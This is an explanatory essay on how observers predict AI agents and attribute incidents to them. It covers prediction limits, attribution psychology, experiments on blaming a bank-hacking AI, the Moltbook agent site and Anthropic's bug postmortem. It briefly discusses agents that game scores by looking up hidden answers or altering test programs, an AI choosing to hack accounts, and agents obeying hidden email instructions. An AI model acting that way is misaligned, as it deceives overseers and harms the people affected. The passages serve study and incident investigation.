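But understanding the idea behind the move is easier than confirming that the move was better than the alternatives, and winning the game doesn't confirm it either. AlphaGo's judgement came partly from playing a vast number of games against itself. Lee knew every rule and law that AlphaGo did, but he didn't have that experience of which positions tend to lead to a win. It isn't obvious where this kind of knowledge fits in the simple contrast between the river water and the air conditioner.

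People may be able to learn some of what a machine knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. They kept only concepts that another AI could learn and that contained information missing from human games. They then selected puzzles that illustrated each concept, with AlphaZero's solutions.

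Four top grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, tried to solve puzzles before and after studying examples with solutions. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) report in the published version that all four improved, but they call the study preliminary and small.

Because the solutions came from AlphaZero, a higher score meant that a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move more often. The grandmasters were, in effect, learning to predict a stronger player in certain positions. This is good evidence that partial prediction can improve with teaching, though some of the gain could have come from practice, and four people are too few to tell. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had removed concepts that another AI could not learn. A grandmaster who chose the right move may also not have been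 able to explain it.

### What past behaviour can rule out

A player who fails to predict Deep Blue lacks its ability to calculate. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive a limit that would apply even to an observer with unlimited ability to calculate. They ask how far complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour in one setting determines what it will do in another. The basic result makes three main assumptions:

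- The agent behaves as if it used a causal model of the world, which specifies how each variable depends on others. It need not literally contain such a model.
- It chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer can measure this utility, *Y*, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- It is "grounded", which means that its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision in the setting where the observer has watched it.

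These assumptions make prediction easier, because they exclude agents that are confused or that pursue something nobody has measured. They also give the observer data on every decision in every relevant circumstance. Prediction can still fail, because two causal models can make identical predictions about the old setting but different ones about the new setting.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Let *Y* = 1 be a good outcome, and let *Z* record whether a patient's blood pressure is at a certain level. In the old setting, 40% of patients have *Z* = 1. Among those patients, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes *Z* at 1 for everyone.

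Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice. But the other 60% of patients had *Z* = 0, and the data do not show how such people would respond once the second drug had changed their blood pressure. Let Δ be the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0 in the new setting, according to the AI's model. The lowest value of Δ that fits the data is

min Δ = P₁(*Z* = 1, *Y* = 1) + P₀(*Z* = 1, *Y* = 0) − 1

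where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities in the old setting under treatments 1 and 0. Here that gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. It corresponds to a model in which treatment 1 fails for all of the untested 60% and treatment 0 works for all of them. Treatment 1 would then succeed for 40% of patients and treatment 0 for 80%. The opposite extreme gives a Δ of +0.8. Since Δ could be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

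The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the lowest possible Δ is above zero. If the success rates among patients with *Z* = 1 stayed the same, the minimum would be above zero once more than two thirds of past patients had *Z* = 1. If 90% did, the minimum would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the AI would have to prefer treatment 1. So past behaviour is a better guide when the conditions of the new setting were already common in the old one.

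Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this bound for any number of decisions, and show that it is exact. If the data don't rule out a decision, it is better than a given alternative under at least one model that fits the data, and worse under another. If the agent knows that something has changed but nobody specifies how, the lowest possible Δ is −1 for every pair of decisions, and past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

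Weaker assumptions widen the range. When Bellot and colleagues allow the AI's probabilities in the medical example to be slightly wrong, the minimum falls from −0.4 to −0.55. They also consider an AI that has learned a substitute for the measured goal, as can happen with reward hacking. If a good measured outcome also counts as good by the substitute at least 90% of the time, the minimum is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two relate, the minimum is −1. An operator who relies on these bounds therefore needs some evidence about what the AI is pursuing.

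Some of an agent's beliefs can't be determined from its behaviour, however long someone watches it. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair, from the agent's point of view, if the agent believes its utility would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Suppose the average utility for people in one group is 0.7. The agent could believe that changing their group would alter this by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always includes zero, so behaviour alone can never prove that the agent intends to be unfair. The range is also always one unit wide, so behaviour alone can't show that the agent is close to fair.

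For safety, though, the operator may only need to rule out one dangerous decision, rather than identify the agent's exact choice. The theorem shows when past behaviour is enough to do that without inspecting the agent's internals. When it isn't, more data of the same type will not help. The figure of −0.4 is already calculated from exact probabilities, so data from a million more patients in the old setting would not change it. Bellot and colleagues show that data from additional settings can narrow the range, and they argue for designing or inferring agents' world models. In the medical example, the most direct remedy would be a trial of both treatments in patients who take the second drug.

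## How people attribute causes and purposes to machines

Observers often can't tell what goal an AI is pursuing from its past behaviour alone. People usually assume one anyway, using habits they learned from dealing with other people. Psychologists have studied these habits since the 1940s, and their results suggest which mistakes operators are likely to make about whether an AI caused an event and whether it acted deliberately.

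### Person, situation and purpose

Attribution theory is the study of how people explain behaviour. Much of it goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, whose 1958 book separated personal causality, where someone intends the result, from impersonal causality, which includes what people do by accident. According to *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010), researchers soon merged this distinction into the one between causes in the person and causes in the situation.

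A machine's behaviour can have an internal cause without being intentional, as when a timing bug makes a controller close the wrong valve. Everyday words reflect the same distinction. Calling a computer sluggish attributes a lasting property to it, while calling it stubborn also credits it with something like a will.

When people explain behaviour, they tend to put too much weight on character and too little on the situation. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew that the writer had not chosen which side to argue, they tended to think that the writer of a pro-Castro essay favoured Castro. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias or the fundamental attribution error. Waytz and colleagues cite experiments in which people explained behaviour by character more often when they had a greater need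 for control or expected to meet the person again. Operators often have a strong need to control the systems they run, and expect to keep dealing with them.

An AI agent's situation includes its system prompt, its scaffold and the exact wording of its task. Anyone who blamed Grok's character for claims caused by its sabotaged prompt would have made the same mistake as the readers of the Castro essays.

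People also see purposes where there is no person. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle with a flap like a door. Most viewers described characters who chased, fought and escaped. Heider later wrote that the events are "a chaos of juxtaposed items" if viewers see only movements, but become "a unified structure" once viewers attribute motives to the shapes. A story about a bully is easier to remember than a list of positions, and it helps the viewer guess what will happen next. The real purpose behind the movements was that of the people who made the film.

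### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, which uses what the system's parts are supposed to do. Someone could in principle predict a chess program's move from the voltages in its circuits or from its code, but it is far quicker to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will play the best move it can find.

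This works as a method of prediction whether or not the program has a mind. A driver who says the satnav "thinks we're on the other road" can use that description to predict its next instruction without believing the device is conscious. Dennett went further and held that if the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in rich detail, the system really does have beliefs, because there is nothing more to having them. Many philosophers disagree, but an operator who only wants to predict what an agent will do next does not need to settle the question.

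Being polite to a machine isn't good evidence of believing that it has a mind either. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for their opinion than when another computer or a paper questionnaire did. This may be a social reflex that people show regardless of what they believe about the computer.

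Rao and colleagues tested more directly whether people think an AI means what it says. They showed 59 Mandarin speakers short written exchanges. In one, a person says they ate fried chicken all day and receives the reply "You ate so healthily!" About half the participants believed an AI companion had written the replies, and the others believed a person had. Participants later classified each mismatched reply as ironic, a misunderstanding, polite or something else.

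Participants chose the ironic interpretation significantly less often when they believed the reply came from an AI, although the words were the same. Their brain responses to AI irony were also weaker, including at a late stage that researchers associate with rejecting a literal meaning. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take only a partial intentional stance towards AI. The researchers prepared all the replies in advance, so the experiment measured readers' assumptions and could not show whether any AI intends irony. They did not preregister the study, and 59 people is a modest number for comparing two groups. Still, the study suggests that people can see too little purpose in a machine's behaviour as well as too much.

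### Why unreliable machines seem to have minds

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, especially mental states, to something non-human. In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors explain why people do it more in some cases than in others. First, people know more about themselves and other humans than about unfamiliar things, so they start from that knowledge, especially if the thing looks or moves like a person. Second, they want company. Third, they want to understand, predict and control their surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation.

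Surprise matters most for effectance. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley says that you don't need to think about your car when it starts as usual, but when it doesn't start, "then you give it a mind" and get angry with it.

Waytz and colleagues first studied two groups of students, one of 49 people and one of 63. Students whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52) or behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34). Other factors, such as how much the students knew about computers, could explain these correlations, so the researchers then ran experiments.

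In one experiment, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, so its owner could not tell which to expect. The table gives the average ratings of humanlike mental qualities in this experiment and three others.

| Participants | Comparison | Average ratings | Scale | Reported effect size |
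|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Unpredictable or predictable gadgets | 2.02 and 1.69 | 1–7 | *d* = 1.03 |
| 23, in a brain scanner | Unpredictable or predictable gadgets | 2.73 and 1.58 | 1–5 | *d* = 1.36 |
| 55 museum visitors | Robot answering "yes" to 5, 8 or 2 of 10 questions | 1.87, 1.57 and 1.26 | 1–5 | *r* = 0.34 |
| 63 | Predicting a robot's actions for money, or only watching | 2.20 and 1.65 | 1–7 | *d* = 0.56 |

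The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary. The figure of 1.03 for the first experiment looks too high. The two standard deviations were 1.15 and 0.86, so a difference of 0.33 is only about a third of a standard deviation. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings gives about 0.6. Average ratings were also close to the bottom of the scale in most of these experiments, so few people are likely to have thought that a gadget had a mind, even though unpredictability made them somewhat less reluctant to credit it with one.

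The experiment that paid people for correct predictions is the best evidence that motivation matters, because both groups watched the same robot do the same things. People who had to predict its actions, for a dollar per correct answer, attributed more of a mind to it. But they also rated it slightly higher on qualities such as efficiency, and the analysis was not enough to show that the increase was specific to mental qualities. In the museum, ratings of the robot that gave evenly mixed answers differed reliably only from ratings of the one that mostly answered "no".

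The brain scans showed more activity for unpredictable gadgets in part of the prefrontal cortex that people use to think about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues suggest that participants may therefore have meant their answers as more than a metaphor. The scans are weak evidence for this because the region is also active in other tasks, such as processing rewards. However, a wider network of regions linked to social thinking showed related activity.

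Later work gives the effectance explanation some indirect support. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated part of a 2008 study that had found more anthropomorphism among lonely people. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, summarises the results: there was no reliable link with loneliness, but people anthropomorphised gadgets more if they considered them less controllable. The second result is a correlation, so it doesn't replicate the experiments on predictability. The lack of a link with loneliness is not conclusive either. The replication team mention in their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750* that many responses were at the bottom of the scale and that the measures correlated poorly with each other.

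If the effectance explanation is right, operators are most likely to attribute a mind to a machine during an incident, because they didn't expect the event, have lost some control and badly want to know what will happen next. Waytz and colleagues also cite experiments by Carey Morewedge in which people were more likely to attribute bad or unexpected events to an intentional agent, and incidents are usually both. Kasparov's reading of Deep Blue's play fits this pattern, although one case can't confirm it.

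### Choosing between the user, the AI and the developer

People who agree on every step that led to an event may still disagree about which step was the cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on this problem, known as cause selection, with online participants from the UK and the US. Participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party.

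In the first experiment, which had 50 participants, Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. They also rated the AI more blameworthy than Brown, at 78.4 to 45. Of their explanations, 26% referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to a broken norm.

The second experiment varied who made the choices, with a separate group of just over 50 people reading each version.

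| Version | AI: cause | User: cause | AI: blame | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses the goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When Brown told the AI to get the money by hacking the bank, participants rated him as more causal than the AI that carried out the hack. When the AI could choose the means, they rated it as more causal than Brown. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference, even though it was then seeking influence of its own accord.

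These ratings reflect more than whether the loss depended on each party. When Brown dictated the means, participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without him or without the AI, but they rated him 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as having little freedom to do anything except obey. In an earlier study where both parties were human, participants generally saw the person who carried out the act, rather than the person who instigated it, as the cause.

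Part of the reversal may come from differences in wording rather than from who chose the means. The version in which Brown dictated the hack called him "a malicious user". The version in which the AI chose the means omitted that phrase and stressed that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously".

In the third experiment, the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. Participants now rated Brown as more causal whether the AI had dictated the hack or had only told him to make money. Combining these results with those of the second experiment shows how the same role affected the ratings of a human and an AI:

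| Role | Causal rating when a human has it | Causal rating when an AI has it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictates the hack | 82 | 56 |
| Carries out a dictated hack | 84 | 62 |
| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Chooses to hack and does it | 93 | 80 |

The human received the higher rating in every role, so it is hard to argue that people simply prefer to blame the machine. (The paper's text and tables differ by up to about two points on some of the swapped-role figures.) People rated the AI above Brown in the original story because of what each had done, and would have rated a human in the AI's place higher still. A person who receives an instruction can refuse it, which may explain why following one did little to lower Brown's rating.

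The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In the version where the AI chose the means, the developer had failed to carry out adequate security tests. Participants gave the developer a causal rating of 81.8, the AI 73.3 and Brown 38.1. Brown's rating was about 13 points lower than in the second experiment, even though the new story gave participants an extra reason to criticise him, as he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating did not change significantly. In the version where Brown dictated the hack, the developer had released the AI despite knowing that it could attack banks. Brown's rating remained high at 85.7, and the developer's was 77.9.

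Participants also rated the user as less of a cause when the AI was split into parts. In the fifth experiment, they read that a language model had planned the hack and an "agentic tool" had carried it out. If Brown had asked only for money, his causal rating fell to 25.0, half of what it was when the AI was a single system. Participants rated the tool 78.4 and the language model 68.7. Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI reduced its own rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The two parts average 73.5, which makes the reduction much less clear.

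Participants rated each party's responsibility separately, so they did not have to divide a fixed amount among the parties. Adding a developer or describing the AI's components still lowered the user's rating. An incident report could therefore affect how readers judge a user just by naming more or fewer other parties.

Carro and Lagnado's participants chose among known causes, so the results do not show how well people identify an unknown one. They read at the start of each story that investigations had confirmed who carried out the hack, and then read what had triggered it. They never had to consider whether a thief had used a stolen password or someone had altered the logs, whereas investigators of a real incident may not know whether an AI was involved at all. The experiments also used a single type of crime, and Carro and Lagnado cite mixed results from other settings. People tend to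 blame automated vehicles more than human drivers, but in a study set in agriculture they blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

### Blaming the nearest person

People can also blame a human for what an automated system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over a system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

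One of her examples is the accident at Three Mile Island, for which many people initially blamed the operators. The operators did make mistakes, but a light in the control room had misled them. The light showed that a relief valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open.

In a harder case, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators criticised her inattention, but they also found that Uber's safety procedures were inadequate and that its software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

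The driver's inattention was a cause of the accident, so someone can be a moral crumple zone and still have done something wrong. But her job was the kind of monitoring that, as Bainbridge warned, even motivated people can't keep up for long. If many other competent people in the same seat would also have failed to prevent the accident, replacing the driver does little to prevent the next one.

In the story with the developer in Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment, participants had an excuse of this type because the developer said users were expected to supervise the AI continuously. Participants still rated the developer far above Brown for both cause and blame. So people don't automatically choose the nearest human, at least when they know how the developer failed. After a real accident, the company often holds the evidence about its own testing, while the operator's mistake may be obvious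 from the start.

### When mental language helps

Waytz and colleagues' last experiment shows why people may keep using mental language even when it doesn't help them predict anything. They showed 42 people videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes like those in Heider and Simmel's film. Each participant had to think of two of these as humanlike and describe the other two objectively. Participants felt they understood and could predict the humanlike ones better. The researchers didn't test whether these predictions were more accurate, so the experiment shows only that mental language increases confidence.

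An operator can check how accurate her predictions of an agent are by writing them down as probabilities and adding up her surprise, in bits, at what the agent does. Suppose an agent does ten tasks in which it could look up hidden answers, and it looks them up in eight. One operator thinks the agent wants a high score and gives each lookup a probability of 90%, so her total surprise is 7.9 bits. Another thinks of it as a tool that follows the task as written and gives each lookup 20%, so his total is 19.2 bits. In this example, treating the agent as if it had a goal predicted its behaviour better than treating it as an obedient tool.

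A third operator has no view about the agent's goal, but knows that it looked up answers in 80% of similar past tasks. Her total is 7.2 bits, slightly better than the total for the operator who relied on a goal. When there are many similar cases, a simple record of behaviour may be enough.

Attributing a goal to the agent becomes more useful when the situation changes. If the operator blocks access to the hidden answers, how often the agent looked them up before no longer helps predict what it will do. Someone who thinks the agent is pursuing a high score can predict that it will look for another shortcut, such as altering the test program. This prediction could be wrong, but it is specific enough to check.

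Mental language is most likely to mislead when a fault caused the behaviour, because a fault has no goal that would help predict the next fault. It also misleads when the operator attributes the wrong goal to the agent, as in reward hacking, even if "wants" accurately describes how the agent pursues its score.

People may also assume that a machine with one human quality has others. Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of respondents said they scolded their computers when the machines didn't do what they intended. Scolding might change the behaviour of a person who feels shame, but it has no effect on an ordinary computer. Telling a language model that it made a mistake can change its next answer, because the criticism becomes part of its input. This change doesn't show that the model feels ashamed, or that it will behave differently in a new conversation without the criticism.

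Word choice can also affect who gets blamed. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo in which people who perceived more mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. Writing in an incident report that an agent "decided to deceive" its user may therefore shift blame away from the people who deployed it before anyone has established that the agent intended to deceive. It would be safer to describe the action first, then give the suspected goal as a hypothesis, along with what we would expect the agent to do next if the hypothesis is right.

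## Establishing whether an AI was responsible at all

Unlike the participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, investigators of a real incident start with only an effect, such as a deleted database, and have to work out what produced it. The possible sources include:

- An AI acting alone. An agent deletes the database as a step in some other task.
- A person directing an AI. Someone tells the agent to delete it.
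- A person posing as an AI. Someone deletes it by hand while logged in to the agent's account.
- Ordinary software. A clean-up program deletes the wrong files because of a bug, or a script deletes them because its author wanted it to.
- Hardware. A disk fails.
- Chance. Two routine jobs happen to run at the same moment, and each removes the copy that the other relied on.

### Comparing the sources with Bayes' rule

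Bayes' rule gives investigators a way to compare these sources. They give each source a prior, which is its probability before they look at the evidence. They then estimate a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that source were the true one. The rule combines the two:

P(source | evidence) = P(source) × P(evidence | source) ÷ (sum of the same product over all sources)

Suppose something copied thousands of files from a charity's server overnight. The server's log shows commands a few seconds apart for six hours, and after each error message the next command works around the problem. This pattern rules out hardware faults and chance, because neither sends a long series of purposeful commands. The remaining candidates are an AI agent, a human typing commands, and a script.

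| Source | Prior | Likelihood of this log | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 66% |
| Human | 60% | 0.01 | 0.006 | 16% |
| Script | 35% | 0.02 | 0.007 | 18% |

People rarely keep up such a pace for six hours, and scripts rarely adapt to new errors, so the log is 50 times as probable if it came from an agent as if it came from a human, and 25 times as probable as if it came from a script. This evidence moves an agent from the least likely source to the most likely, but there is still about one chance in three that the source was not an agent.

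The answer depends heavily on the prior. If agents carried out only 1% of such intrusions, and humans and scripts kept their relative shares, the same log would imply a 27% probability that an agent was responsible. Investigators can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. "Commands seconds apart" and "no breaks in six hours" largely describe the same fact, but someone who treated them as independent clues, each with the likelihoods in the table, would arrive at 98%.

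Another common error is to leave a source off the list. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the listed sources, so the calculation won't show that one is missing. For example, a human might have used a chatbot to draft each command and then pasted it in. If investigators move 5 percentage points of the human's prior to that possibility and give it a likelihood of 0.25, the agent's probability falls to 50%.

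### An agent alone or an agent under instructions

The charity also can't tell from the log whether anyone told the agent to copy the files. Suppose the 5% prior consists of 2% for an agent acting alone and 3% for an agent that a person directed. Fast, adaptive commands are equally probable in both cases, so both have a likelihood of 0.5. The evidence raises their probabilities to 26% and 39%, but the ratio is still 2 to 3, and a longer log of the same type wouldn't change it.

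Other evidence could change the ratio. Suppose investigators obtain the agent's stored prompts and find no instruction to copy files. They might expect that result 95% of the time if the agent acted alone, and 10% of the time if a person directed it and then deleted the instruction. The odds become 1.9 to 0.3, so if the source was an agent, the probability that it acted alone is 86%.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that outsiders face this problem with every post an agent publishes. For any post an agent might write by itself, an operator could have written a private instruction that produces the same text at the same time, so an observer who can't see the instructions can't tell whether the post is the agent's own or the operator's. The paper presents this as a conjecture. The argument shows that an observer can't be certain, but not that both explanations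 are equally probable. If operators ask for advertisements more often than agents volunteer them, an advertisement is some evidence that an operator asked for it.

They allow one exception, for an agent that reacts to a news event faster than a person could write and send an instruction. But a person could still have told the agent a week earlier to comment on any news about a certain subject.

"Acting alone" is also a matter of degree. An instruction can be as loose as "be helpful" or as specific as the text of a post and the minute to publish it. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents running on the open-source framework OpenClaw, most actions that looked autonomous still involved a person who noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email. Investigators may therefore learn more by asking separately who chose the goal, the method and the timing.

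### Moltbook: people behind the agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days it became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and declared hostility to humanity. Many people took these posts as spontaneous AI behaviour.

There were several reasons to doubt that the AI agents on Moltbook were posting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's finding that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the site's exposed database to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots showed posts that were linked to human marketing accounts or had never existed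 on Moltbook. Even an agent that nobody prompts on the day follows files written by a person. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these files set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

None of this shows which posts came from people. Li tried to find out from the timing of the posts. Most of the agents were supposed to use OpenClaw, which has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at set intervals, usually of four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent prompted only by its heartbeat would post regularly, and that a person who prompted it at other times would disrupt the pattern.

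Li measured how regularly accounts posted with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. An account with intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has an average of 4 hours and a coefficient of about 0.2. One with intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 15.5 and 0.2 hours has the same average but a coefficient of about 1.7. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

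Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had posted at least five times, enough to classify them. Li put 15.3% of these in the autonomous group, 54.8% in the human-influenced group and 29.9% in between. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency were all irregular. Li concluded that human involvement explained the viral stories far better than autonomous AI behaviour did.

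The method has a serious weakness, because an agent can post irregularly without any human help. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. The coefficient of variation of its intervals is then

√(1 − *p*)

which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of the occasions when it wakes. An agent that posts on a quarter of them would score 0.87 and count as mixed, even though nobody had touched it. The first account to post an anti-human manifesto scored 0.881.

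Skipped posts alone can't push the coefficient above 1.0. *Autoreflection* (2026) mentions events that can, such as replies triggered by another user's message, automatic retries after an error, a laptop shutting down, and an owner running out of paid tokens. It argues that very regular posting around the clock can establish that a machine is responsible, while irregular posting is only evidence that a person is. Even regular posting doesn't show that the agent chose what to post, since an operator could have chosen the subject in advance.

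*Form Without Function* (2026) gives evidence against treating irregular accounts as human. It examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of its data. By its own measure, which included comments, 99 were irregular. But their typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and the most active account had produced 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any human can type. These accounts were both irregular and automated, although a person may well have written the program that ran them.

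Li's main check on the method was an accident. A security breach forced Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when it returned on 3 February every agent needed new login credentials. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that humans were running them. Elsewhere, though, the paper reports that 47.9% of accounts active on 3–6 February were autonomous, and explains this by saying that heartbeat-driven agents returned before human operators did. Both explanations can't be right about who came back first. And if every agent needed a person to restore its access, a quick return shows mainly that its owner was paying attention. (The paper also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the times it states are about 68 hours apart.)

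The finding that no viral story began with a clearly autonomous account is also weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the first poster by timing for four of the six stories. If those four had been drawn at random from the classified accounts, there would have been about a 51% chance that none was in the autonomous group, because that group is small.

Li also cites a drop in some subjects after the shutdown, such as anti-human posts, which fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. Li attributes this to operators who did not return. The drop is consistent with human involvement, but media attention and the mix of agents on the site were also changing at the time. In another case, the source was the platform rather than the agent or its owner. Posts about "my human" were common partly because Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

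Timing was more informative about coordination between accounts. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments Li had collected up to 5 February, almost all of them on that day. On the 877 posts where more than one of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment this close together by chance. Li infers that a single human controlled all four accounts, but the accounts' comments were more varied than average, and Li acknowledges there may have been several operators.

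People could have been behind any of the famous posts and were demonstrably behind some of the screenshots, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much of Moltbook was spontaneous. Li had no set of posts whose source was known, so he could not measure the method's error rate. Researchers could create such a set by running some agents themselves and recording every prompt.

### Anthropic's three bugs

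On Moltbook, the obvious suspects were an agent and its operator. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in the answers of its model Claude in August 2025 to three faults in the software and servers that run the model. Users might have suspected that the model had changed or that Anthropic had degraded it on purpose to save computing power, but the postmortem denies that the company ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

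The first fault appeared on 5 August, when Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, ones set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

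A configuration error on 25 August caused a different problem. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The bug sometimes caused Anthropic's shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens to return completely wrong ones. A temporary fix from December 2024 hid this until late August, when engineers removed it because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

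The three faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms. A user's requests tended to stay with the same server, so someone sent to the wrong server was likely to get repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing. The compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users had not submitted them as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change, which had seemed routine.

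Anthropic has an interest in being believed about this, and outsiders can't inspect its servers. Its account of the bugs is still credible, because it gives dates, affected models and fixes, and because the company worked with the team responsible for the compiler. The bugs also make deliberate degradation less likely, since they explain the complaints without it. But they don't rule out a deliberate change at the same time, so outsiders still can't verify the company's denial.

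The strength of the evidence also varies by model. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Investigators can reasonably reverse a change before establishing the cause if they need to stop the harm, though this makes the cause harder to confirm afterwards.

### The records an investigator needs

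Anthropic could trace the decline because it had records of its own software changes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records would let someone investigate an incident involving an agent. It adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes rather than one culprit, and divides the causes of an incident into three types.

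| Type of factor | What it includes | Example | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Features that stay the same between uses, such as training, the system prompt and the scaffold | The scaffold's filter misses a malicious instruction | Version numbers, change logs, scaffold logs |
| Contextual | The task, tools and information in a particular case | An email contains hidden instructions | User prompts, web pages and emails the agent read, tool errors |
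| Cognitive | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent takes the hidden instructions for its user's | Chain of thought, answers and actions |

"Cognitive" here refers to flaws that an investigator can see in the agent's output, and does not imply a humanlike mind. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation), treat a subscription as a single charge (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision), or leave out error handling (action). The chain of thought can help investigators tell these flaws apart, but it may not match the process that produced the action.

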